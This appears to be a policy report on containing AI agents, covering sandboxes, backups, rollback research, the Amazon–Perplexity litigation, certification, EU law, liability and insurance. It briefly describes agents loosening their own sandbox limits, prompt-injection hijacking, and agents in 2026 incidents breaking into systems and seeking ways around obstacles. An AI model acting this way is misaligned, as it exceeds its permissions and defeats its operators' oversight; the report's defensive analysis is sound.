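An unwanted enquiry takes a few minutes of a roofing firm's time, but an agent that damages the firm's customer database could stop the firm's work for days. A deployer can prepare for mistakes in its own systems by limiting where the agent writes and by keeping backups. It can't take these precautions on someone else's system, and the owner may not want the agent there at all.

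### Layers around a change

Suppose a company asks an agent to merge duplicate records in its customer database. Five layers can limit the damage if the agent gets it wrong:

1. A sandbox lets the agent's commands write to one folder and connect only to the systems the task needs.
2. The agent works on a copy of the database and has no password for the live one.
3. Ordinary software compares the copy with the original and shows a person what would change. If the company expects about 400 merges and the preview lists 40,000, the person can stop there.
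4. Before the change goes live, a backup service saves a snapshot under an account that the agent can't use.
5. If something still goes wrong, staff restore the snapshot, following a procedure they have rehearsed.

The sandbox has to limit access to both files and the network. Anthropic explains that a hijacked agent with open network access could send out sensitive files such as login keys, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and reach the network.

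The backup needs a separate account because an agent that can delete live data may also be able to delete the copies. A company that saves a snapshot only at night can lose almost a day of work when it restores one, so it should also save one just before the agent makes a change.

### What two coding agents do by default

OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both offer a sandbox that the operating system enforces, but only Codex turns it on by default. The table draws on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026, and on Anthropic's documentation.

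| | Codex on the user's computer | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for commands | On | Off until the user turns it on |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | Project folder and temporary folders | Project folder and a temporary folder |
| Network access for sandboxed commands | Off | Each new site needs approval |
| What a user can loosen | One start-up option removes the sandbox and all approval prompts | The user can exempt commands from the sandbox or skip prompts |
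| What an administrator can lock | Which sandbox modes staff may choose | Whether the sandbox is compulsory, and its stricter settings |

By default, Claude Code depends heavily on its auto-mode classifier, which missed about one in nine dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Codex's sandbox works without classifying commands as dangerous or safe, but a bad command can still ruin files inside the project folder.

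Claude Code's sandbox, when turned on, covers only shell commands, so the agent's file-editing tools and any tool servers on the computer run outside it. If the sandbox blocks a command, the agent may retry it outside the sandbox, often after asking for approval. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. An organisation can close most of these gaps by locking the stricter settings, or by running the whole program inside a container or virtual machine.

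Some settings let an agent loosen its own limits. If a user exempts a command from the sandbox and that command reads its instructions from a project file, the agent can edit the file and then run the command outside the sandbox. With file limits off, a sandboxed command can rewrite Claude Code's settings to gain wider access next time. Anthropic prevents a downloaded project's own settings from turning off the file limits. A containment standard should also prevent an agent from changing any file that defines its limits.

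Codex's network settings are easy to get wrong. A user who turns on network access to download one software package opens the whole internet to Codex unless they also turn on a second feature that applies an allowlist. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes stricter central settings for the company's own staff, which keep Codex in the sandbox and require approval before it connects to an unfamiliar site.

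For rollback, Codex relies on Git, which saves successive versions of a project. The sandbox makes Git's folder read-only, so a command that ruins the working files can't also erase the saved versions. But OpenAI only advises users to save their work in Git before handing over a task and often after that. Users who don't may have no recent version to return to. Git also does not restore a live database.

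Codex also always asks for approval before it calls a connected tool that carries a "destructive" label. The tool's developer supplies this label through MCP, and Waghmare and Sufi note that the protocol's specification treats such labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted source. The labels also don't include the information a deployer needs to plan a recovery, such as how to reverse an action, who has the authority to reverse it, what that would cost and how long it remains possible.

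### Research on undoing an agent's actions

Researchers approach undoing an agent's actions in three main ways. Reversal restores the earlier state, as when software moves a file back to its old folder. Compensation makes up for an action that can't be reversed exactly, for instance by returning unwanted laptops and paying a restocking fee. Holding effects back avoids the need for either. For example, an agent might queue 50 emails, which software would send only after the whole task passed its checks.

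Much of the work on compensation builds on sagas, a database technique from 1987. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that a saga splits a long job into smaller steps and pairs each step with a compensating operation that undoes its effects. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but then can't rent a car, software cancels the hotel and the flight. RAC looks for a compensating operation for each tool. The alternative is to prompt the model to clean up after a failure, but the model must then work out what it needs from its history and the tool descriptions.

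Two other systems that *POLAR* compares prepare their undo steps at different times. SagaLLM has a model write them while it plans the task, then runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS saves a checkpoint before each batch of actions, and a separate undo agent lists the actions as they happen. STRATUS then keeps or reverses the batch based on a severity score. *POLAR* criticises both systems for letting people audit the rollback only after the actions have run. That is a serious weakness for a deployer who must decide beforehand whether an action is safe to allow. Undo steps that the tool's developer has written and tested would be easier to approve in advance.

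Restoring the agent itself from a checkpoint can cause new mistakes. *Revisable by Design* distinguishes an agent's knowledge from the changes it has made in the world, and a checkpoint restores only the knowledge. If the agent paid an invoice after the checkpoint, the restored agent has no record of the payment and may pay again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, counts such duplicated actions among the most harmful recovery failures. Waghmare and Sufi cite ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects and uses the record to restrict what a restored agent can retry.

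Actions also become harder to undo when several agents work at once. If one agent changes a price and another sends invoices at that price, reversing the price change leaves the invoices wrong. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, the rule that allows an action also allows the compensating step that would undo it. Actions with no compensating step need explicit authorisation. The paper acknowledges that rollback is the part of its design furthest ahead of the software that companies actually run.

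There is little evidence on how often any of this works. *Always-On Agents* found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covered (about 6%). None of the 435 measured how well a system undoes a tool's effects after the agent's permission has lapsed. This matters because an administrator who discovers a bad change may well revoke the agent's access before the change is undone. Existing tests are of limited help. The RAC researchers considered a benchmark that simulates failing tools, but its tasks only read data, so a failure left nothing to undo. A better test would interrupt an agent at random points in tasks that make changes, then compare the recovered system with its original state.

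### Why restoring a database is not enough

In an invented case, an agent updating a manufacturer's stock records wrongly sets the copper stock to zero at 10:00. A minute later, the company's ordering software buys 50 tonnes at $10,000 a tonne and emails three customers that their orders will be late. Staff notice at 11:00 and restore a snapshot from 9:55.

The stock record is now correct, but the company still owes $500,000 for copper it doesn't need. If the price has fallen by 2%, reselling the copper loses $10,000 plus fees. The customers may have read the emails and ordered elsewhere. Restoring the snapshot also removed every genuine entry made since 9:55. If the same database held the purchase record, staff may not learn about the copper until it arrives.

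*Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. Someone who found the false stock entry could then trace it to one purchase and three emails. The company would have to store those links outside the database, or restoring the snapshot would erase them too. Holding large purchases for two hours would have prevented the loss, though it would also briefly delay purchases when the company really had run out of copper.

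### When the site's owner refuses the agent

A deployer can't take snapshots of another company's system, and the user's permission may not be enough to let an agent use it. A user can pass on only the access they have, and a website may allow customers but not agents acting for them.

Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, have been in court over this since November 2025. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for the user. On Amazon's site, the assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page. The user's own browser sends every request to Amazon.

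In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising its Comet assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser. According to the letter, Amazon blocked Comet in August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. Amazon argued that agents should identify themselves so that it can monitor them and restrict those that put customers' data at risk. It cited reports that attackers could hijack Comet through prompt injection. It also complained that Comet might miss the best price or the option of adding an item to an existing delivery.

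In a post quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*, Perplexity replied that Amazon was denying people the right to have an assistant act for them. Perplexity told the appeals court that its agent acts no differently from a person using a browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). It also accused Amazon of trying to suppress a rival product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

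Amazon's argument is strongest on disclosure, because a shop that can't tell an agent from a customer can't restrict a faulty agent or report it to its operator. But a shop that recognises every agent can also turn away agents that ignore its advertisements or compare its prices with a competitor's. A law could address both concerns by requiring agents to identify themselves and limiting the reasons a very large shop can refuse them.

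### How US computer-misuse law applies

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation or exceeds their authorised access. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains that courts have recently read it narrowly. In *Van Buren* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds their authorised access by entering off-limits files or databases, not by using permitted information for an improper purpose. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that automatically collecting public web pages is not unauthorised access.

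In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit found a company liable because it kept using Facebook's site after Facebook had blocked it and told it to stop. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney relied on that case to bar Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that, under her ruling, an agent's access could be illegal even with the user's permission.

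The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August. It held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person" under the CFAA, and that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The court was also concerned that Amazon's theory could expose users to criminal liability (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

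The ruling is a narrow win for Perplexity. The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the CFAA and California's similar law, and sent the case back to the lower court. Its reasoning depended on the fact that the user's browser contacted Amazon directly. Ropes & Gray warn that the result could differ for an agent that contacts a website from its supplier's servers, as many cloud agents do.

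Website owners can still enforce their terms of service. After winning its appeal under the CFAA, hiQ lost to LinkedIn on breach of contract and accepted a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent injunction. The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can regulate access through its terms for users. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon might therefore bring claims against the users themselves.

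Amazon has since relied more on contracts. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reported that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, which also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and shown Muse's users a notice that unauthorised agents violate Amazon's Conditions of Use. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use these details without seeing them.

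The August ruling could also make the CFAA hard to apply when an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter, as happened in tests in 2026. If the agent is only a tool, the CFAA applies only if a person intentionally accessed the system, and a tester who believed the agent was confined may not have intended any access. The court left open whether suppliers could be liable in other ways, including through tort claims, and victims may have to rely on those other kinds of liability.

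Deployers can reduce their own risk by making agents identify themselves and by ending a task when a site refuses access. Software outside the model should enforce the stop, because several agents in the 2026 incidents looked for ways around obstacles.

### What standards require

ISO/IEC 27001, the certifiable security standard, covers some of these layers but isn't specific to agents. Its list of controls includes backups, change management and the separation of development, test and live systems. A company can leave out a control if it justifies the omission, so a certificate alone doesn't prove that all of these controls are in place.

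Voluntary guidance from IMDA and US agencies is the main basis for sandboxing agents, limiting their network access to an allowlist and requiring approval for irreversible actions. Previewing each change, testing undo steps and linking outside effects to the records behind them are good practice but not established requirements.

Snapshots that the agent can't delete would be among the easiest safeguards to require. An auditor could check this by logging in to a test copy of the system with the agent's credentials and trying to delete one.

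## Who checks compliance and who pays for harm

An auditor can check that an agent is blocked from deleting backups by trying to delete one with the agent's credentials, but this only shows whether the block works on the day of the test. For it to keep working, someone has to repeat the test when the agent changes, report failures and pay for the harm they cause. Certifiers, regulators, courts and insurers have each taken on part of this work, but many of their rules were written before agents became common.

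### A certificate for one agent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US start-up, launched a certificate for AI agents called AIUC-1 in 2025. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, includes the certificate's requirements as of that month. A company has to limit its agent's access to data by task and role, prevent unauthorised tool calls, keep logs and name the people accountable for changes. Outside experts have to test the agent's tool calls at least every three months.

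In AIUC's example, an agent might issue an unauthorised refund. The company shows which tools the agent may call, its rate or transaction limits, and the log of its calls. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its scope. The report records what the tester found, what the company fixed and whether the fix passed a second test.

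Schellman, the first firm authorised to assess companies against AIUC-1, says in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) that certification usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps, helps the company close them and runs the technical tests. An auditor such as Schellman then examines the evidence, and AIUC issues the certificate. The full audit is annual.

AIUC-1 comes closer than any other certificate to testing the limits that access-control theory calls for. But human approval of sensitive actions is a supplementary control, the requirement for a way to intervene in real time is optional, and no requirement deals specifically with undoing an agent's actions. A customer who needs to stop an agent quickly or reverse its changes therefore has to ask for evidence beyond the certificate.

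Three months is also a long time for an agent whose owner can change its model or tools in an afternoon. AIUC-1 requires internal tests before changes that the company has classed as needing formal review, so the company's own classification determines which changes require these tests. AIUC's response to the Board lists changes that should trigger reassessment, including a new model, tool, permission or approval threshold. AIUC generally prefers to retest only the affected parts, which would make frequent checks more affordable.

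In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser objects that the same organization, AIUC, writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. The company seeking a certificate also chooses the auditor and decides which agent to submit. Zeltser compares this to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

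AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would cost AIUC itself money. How strongly this motivates AIUC to certify carefully depends on how much of each loss it bears rather than passes to other insurers. Buyers can partly protect themselves by checking that the certificate covers the model version and tools they will use, and by asking for the latest quarterly results.

### Certificates for management systems

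Auditors can certify an organisation's system for managing AI against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. They check, for example, the organisation's policies, responsibilities and impact assessments. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) explains that the standard covers management processes and does not measure how an AI system behaves. A company could in principle hold the certificate while running a purchasing agent with no spending cap, if it had assessed and accepted the risk under its own procedures.

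*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ISO/IEC 42001, which manages risk to the organisation, from the EU's AI Act, which is concerned with risk to people outside it. An agent that sends a stranger 60 emails may pose no risk to the company using it. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is still useful to a company with many agents, because somebody has to be responsible for the policies it uses to approve each one.

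Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for the audit company Eticas, compared their list of AI risks with 18 laws, standards and other frameworks. They found close matches for risks specific to agents in only five, including AIUC-1 and OWASP's list. The EU AI Act and NIST's general risk framework had weaker matches, and the other 11, including ISO/IEC 42001, had none. Bias and privacy each had close matches in at least ten frameworks.

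Eticas' own staff judged the matches, and the result depends partly on how they sorted the risks into categories. They put several of OWASP's agent risks under security, a category that the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 both match closely. The study is therefore good evidence that few frameworks address agents directly, but weaker evidence that their general rules leave agents uncovered.

### Formal standards in preparation

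European standards bodies are writing standards to support the AI Act. Once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Following ISO/IEC 42001 does not give a company this "presumption of conformity". Nannini and colleagues give the stages that the relevant drafts had reached by early April 2026.

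| Standard | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18286, CEN-CENELEC | Quality management | Public enquiry completed in January |
| prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC | Risk management, including the system's level of autonomy | Working draft |
| prEN 18229-1, CEN-CENELEC | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Working draft |
| prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC | Cybersecurity, including control of privileges | Working draft |
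| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance on threats such as prompt injection | Final draft registered in March |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance on human oversight | Draft ballot opened in November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 22989, amendment | Terminology, expected to define AI agents | In progress |

None of these is a standard for agents alone. CEN-CENELEC was aiming to finish its drafts by the end of 2026. The cybersecurity draft may matter most for containment, because Nannini and colleagues argue that only limits outside the model can meet the Act's security requirement.

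The two ISO guidance documents contain no requirements that an auditor could test. ETSI, another European standards body, left browsers with built-in agents out of its draft security standard for browsers. IEEE's 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems is complete, but Eticas found nothing in it that matches the risks of agents.

### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the Act's existing definitions cover them, but calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary".

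The EU AI Act gives different duties to the provider of a model, the provider that builds a system around it and the deployer that uses the system. A model provider has to document the model for those who build on it, comply with copyright law and summarise the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the model provider also has to test it against attacks, secure it and report serious incidents.

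A system provider's main duties apply only if the system is high-risk. They include managing risks, keeping logs, making human oversight possible and assessing the system before sale. A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. One company can have all three roles.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but one that pays invoices, emails suppliers or edits a customer database usually is not, even if it could do a lot of damage. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of such software, but Nannini and colleagues point out that it can't require an agent to be harmless when it works normally. They found no other EU law that requires this before sale.

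The division of duties between provider and deployer works poorly when an agent chooses its own tools. Suppose a company buys an agent to sort office email. If the company connects it to job applications and tells it to rank the candidates, the company changes the system's purpose and takes on the provider's duties. But if the agent finds the applications while clearing a backlog and starts ranking candidates unprompted, neither the provider nor the company chose the new purpose.

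Under draft Commission guidance, suppliers of agent platforms would have to either exclude high-risk uses consistently in their documentation, marketing and contracts or accept the high-risk duties, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. An exclusion in a contract may settle who is responsible, but the agent could still rank the applications unless it lost access to them.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that the distinction between provider and deployer no longer holds when a deployer takes an openly available model, adds the software that makes it an agent and connects it to a live database. That case seems manageable, because whoever assembles the system can be treated as its provider, but gradual changes in an agent's behaviour are harder to deal with.

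The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. Nannini and colleagues consider it normal operation when an agent chooses from a documented list of tools its provider has tested. Learning that alters the model after release may count as a modification. An agent that slowly accumulates memories or finds new combinations of tools might change just as much, without any single event that prompts a new assessment.

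They conclude that a high-risk agent whose changes nobody can trace cannot meet the Act's requirements. They recommend saving versions of the agent's tool list, memory and rules, and comparing its behaviour with what the provider originally assessed. A tool list that the agent can't extend would make that comparison easier and limit harm.

The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties. Its amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Model providers' duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, and the disclosure duties in Article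 50 took effect the same day.

Systems already on the market get more time to comply, but a significant design change after the relevant date triggers the full duties, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For agents already on the market, the timing will depend largely on whether replacing the model or adding a payment tool counts as such a change.

### Who has to report an incident

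Under Article 73 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Providers generally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but less time for deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure. This duty will have little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply.

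The Act's reporting duty would not cover most mistakes by office agents. If a purchasing agent paid the wrong supplier $36,000, its provider would usually not have to tell the authorities. The US agencies' reporting practices do cover unauthorised payments, but following them is voluntary. Since January 2025, a separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has required European financial firms to report major technology incidents, which can include those caused by an agent.

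Near-misses also show which limits work. AIUC proposes that financial firms classify incidents and near-misses in the same way, recording the cause, the time to detection and the control that prevented or limited the loss. If firms shared those records, they could begin to work out how often a cap or an allowlist stops an agent, which they can't do from public incident reports.

### Product liability from December 2026

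New EU product liability rules are due to apply from 9 December 2026. Software, including AI, will count as a product, so an injured person will not have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. They will still have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, although courts can presume some of this when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

A company that sells an agent under its own brand can be liable even if another company made the model. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses that the rules cover harm to people but not lost money. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) explains that manufacturers can also be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates while they control the software. Each EU country must put the directive into national law, and as of 4 December Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament.

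The directive's definition of damage leaves out much of the harm agents are likely to do:

- If a defective agent deletes a family's photos, the family can claim, because the directive covers the loss of private data.
- If it deletes a roofing firm's customer database, the firm can't claim under these rules, because they exclude data used for professional purposes and compensate only individuals.
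- If it pays $2,000 to the wrong person, the loss is purely financial and the rules do not cover it.
- If its messages cause a medically recognised psychological injury, the recipient may be able to claim.

The rules therefore give suppliers a reason to prevent deletions on home computers but little reason to cap payments. They also cover products on the market or in use, so it is doubtful they would help someone harmed by an unreleased model during a test.

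The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but the Commission withdrew it. According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the agent incidents of 2026 have revived the debate, including over who is responsible for harm during testing. Members of the European Parliament are divided over bringing such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

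### What insurers will cover

Nannini and colleagues say that traditional insurers have been using broad exclusions to avoid covering AI risks. They link this to agents that change faster than insurers can recalculate the risk. A business therefore can't assume that its ordinary liability policy covers its agent.

Some specialised insurance is available only if the agent passes tests. AIUC links its certificate to insurance through the Lloyd's of London market, as its co-founder Rajiv Dattani discusses in Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*. There is little public evidence on what such policies exclude, how much they pay or whether anyone has made a claim, so it is hard to tell how well they would protect a victim.

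Containment could make agents easier to insure by limiting the largest possible loss. The hypothetical purchasing agent could lose $36,000 in three hours without a cap, but only $2,000 with a daily cap. An insurer could price coverage for the capped agent without predicting how its model behaves, as long as the payment service enforces the cap.

Caps matter more when many customers use the same model, because one fault can affect all of them at once. If 1,000 insured companies ran that purchasing agent and it failed at all of them on the same day, they would lose a total of $36 million without caps and $2 million with them. AIUC asks financial firms to track figures such as the value and speed of the transactions an agent can make and the number of firms that depend on the same model.

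### Voluntary standards, binding rules or liability

Voluntary standards can change quickly. AIUC updates its requirements every quarter, while the EU has postponed its main high-risk duties by 16 months, partly to give standards bodies time to finish. Galdon Clavell and colleagues estimate that agents went from a new idea to a common way of using AI in about 18 months, which is less time than it takes to negotiate many laws.

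Voluntary standards rely on customer demand, and customers demand protection for themselves. A bank may refuse to buy an uncertified agent, but Hugging Face was not a customer for the agents that broke into its systems, and a stranger who receives an agent's emails is not a customer either. Voluntary standards are therefore more promising for payments, where the deployer often bears the loss, than for harm to outsiders.

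Binding minimum rules would protect outsiders even if no customer asked for that protection. Critics can argue that such rules become outdated, citing the AI Act, whose concept of a fixed purpose already fits agents poorly. Detailed rules could also burden a small business whose agent only reads documents.

A narrower law could avoid much of that problem. It could require any agent that spends money, contacts outsiders or changes other people's systems to have an identifiable operator, a log the agent can't edit and a tested way to stop it. These requirements would still apply if the model or protocol changed. Setting numerical caps in law would be harder, because the right cap depends on each company's normal workload.

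Making companies liable for the harm their agents cause lets them choose how to prevent it, and they know their own work best. A company that pays for every wrong deletion can decide whether backups, approvals or narrower permissions are the cheapest safeguard, and the law need not change when the technology does. But liability works only if the victim can find the operator and prove what happened, and if the operator can pay. It also comes too late for someone whose private data an agent has already published.

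Liability depends on identification and logs, but a company has little reason to provide them to help people who might sue it. This is a strong argument for making those two requirements binding first. Voluntary standards can then specify how to test them, and compulsory insurance could help where operators are too small to pay for the harm their agents could do.

### Registers of agents

A register could help victims find an agent's operator. The AI Act provides for an EU database of high-risk systems, but it lists products rather than individual agents, and most office agents will not be in it. AIUC recommends that financial firms keep inventories of their agents and tools. An inventory would help a firm switch off a forgotten agent, but outsiders couldn't consult it.

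A public register would be more manageable if it listed only the operators of agents that write to outside systems. Each entry could give a contact address and the public key that websites need to check the operator's signatures. Registering every agent would be impractical because many sub-agents exist only briefly, and it would raise the same privacy problem as making agents identify their users to websites.

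### Rules that tighten as agents become more capable

The EU's AI Act already has stricter rules for more powerful models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that this threshold misses capability that a model gains after training, for example from tools, memory or more computing time for each answer. In the paper's illustration, a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴, which is below the threshold, if the model did more computing while in use.

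When the Commission decides whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk, it can consider the model's autonomy and use of tools as well as the training threshold. But the designation applies to the model, and much of the danger comes from what a deployer lets the agent do.

A rule could instead set stricter requirements for agents with broader permissions. An agent that can only read public pages might only need to be listed in the company's inventory. One that can spend $2,000 a day could need an enforced spending cap and a tested way to shut it down, and one that can move customers' money could need an independent test before it goes live. Moving an agent to a more capable model would require a new test even if its permissions stayed the same, because the new model might get past obstacles that stopped the old one. The rule would also have to consider the combined permissions of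 all a company's agents, or the company could avoid the strictest tier by dividing the work among fifty agents with narrow permissions.
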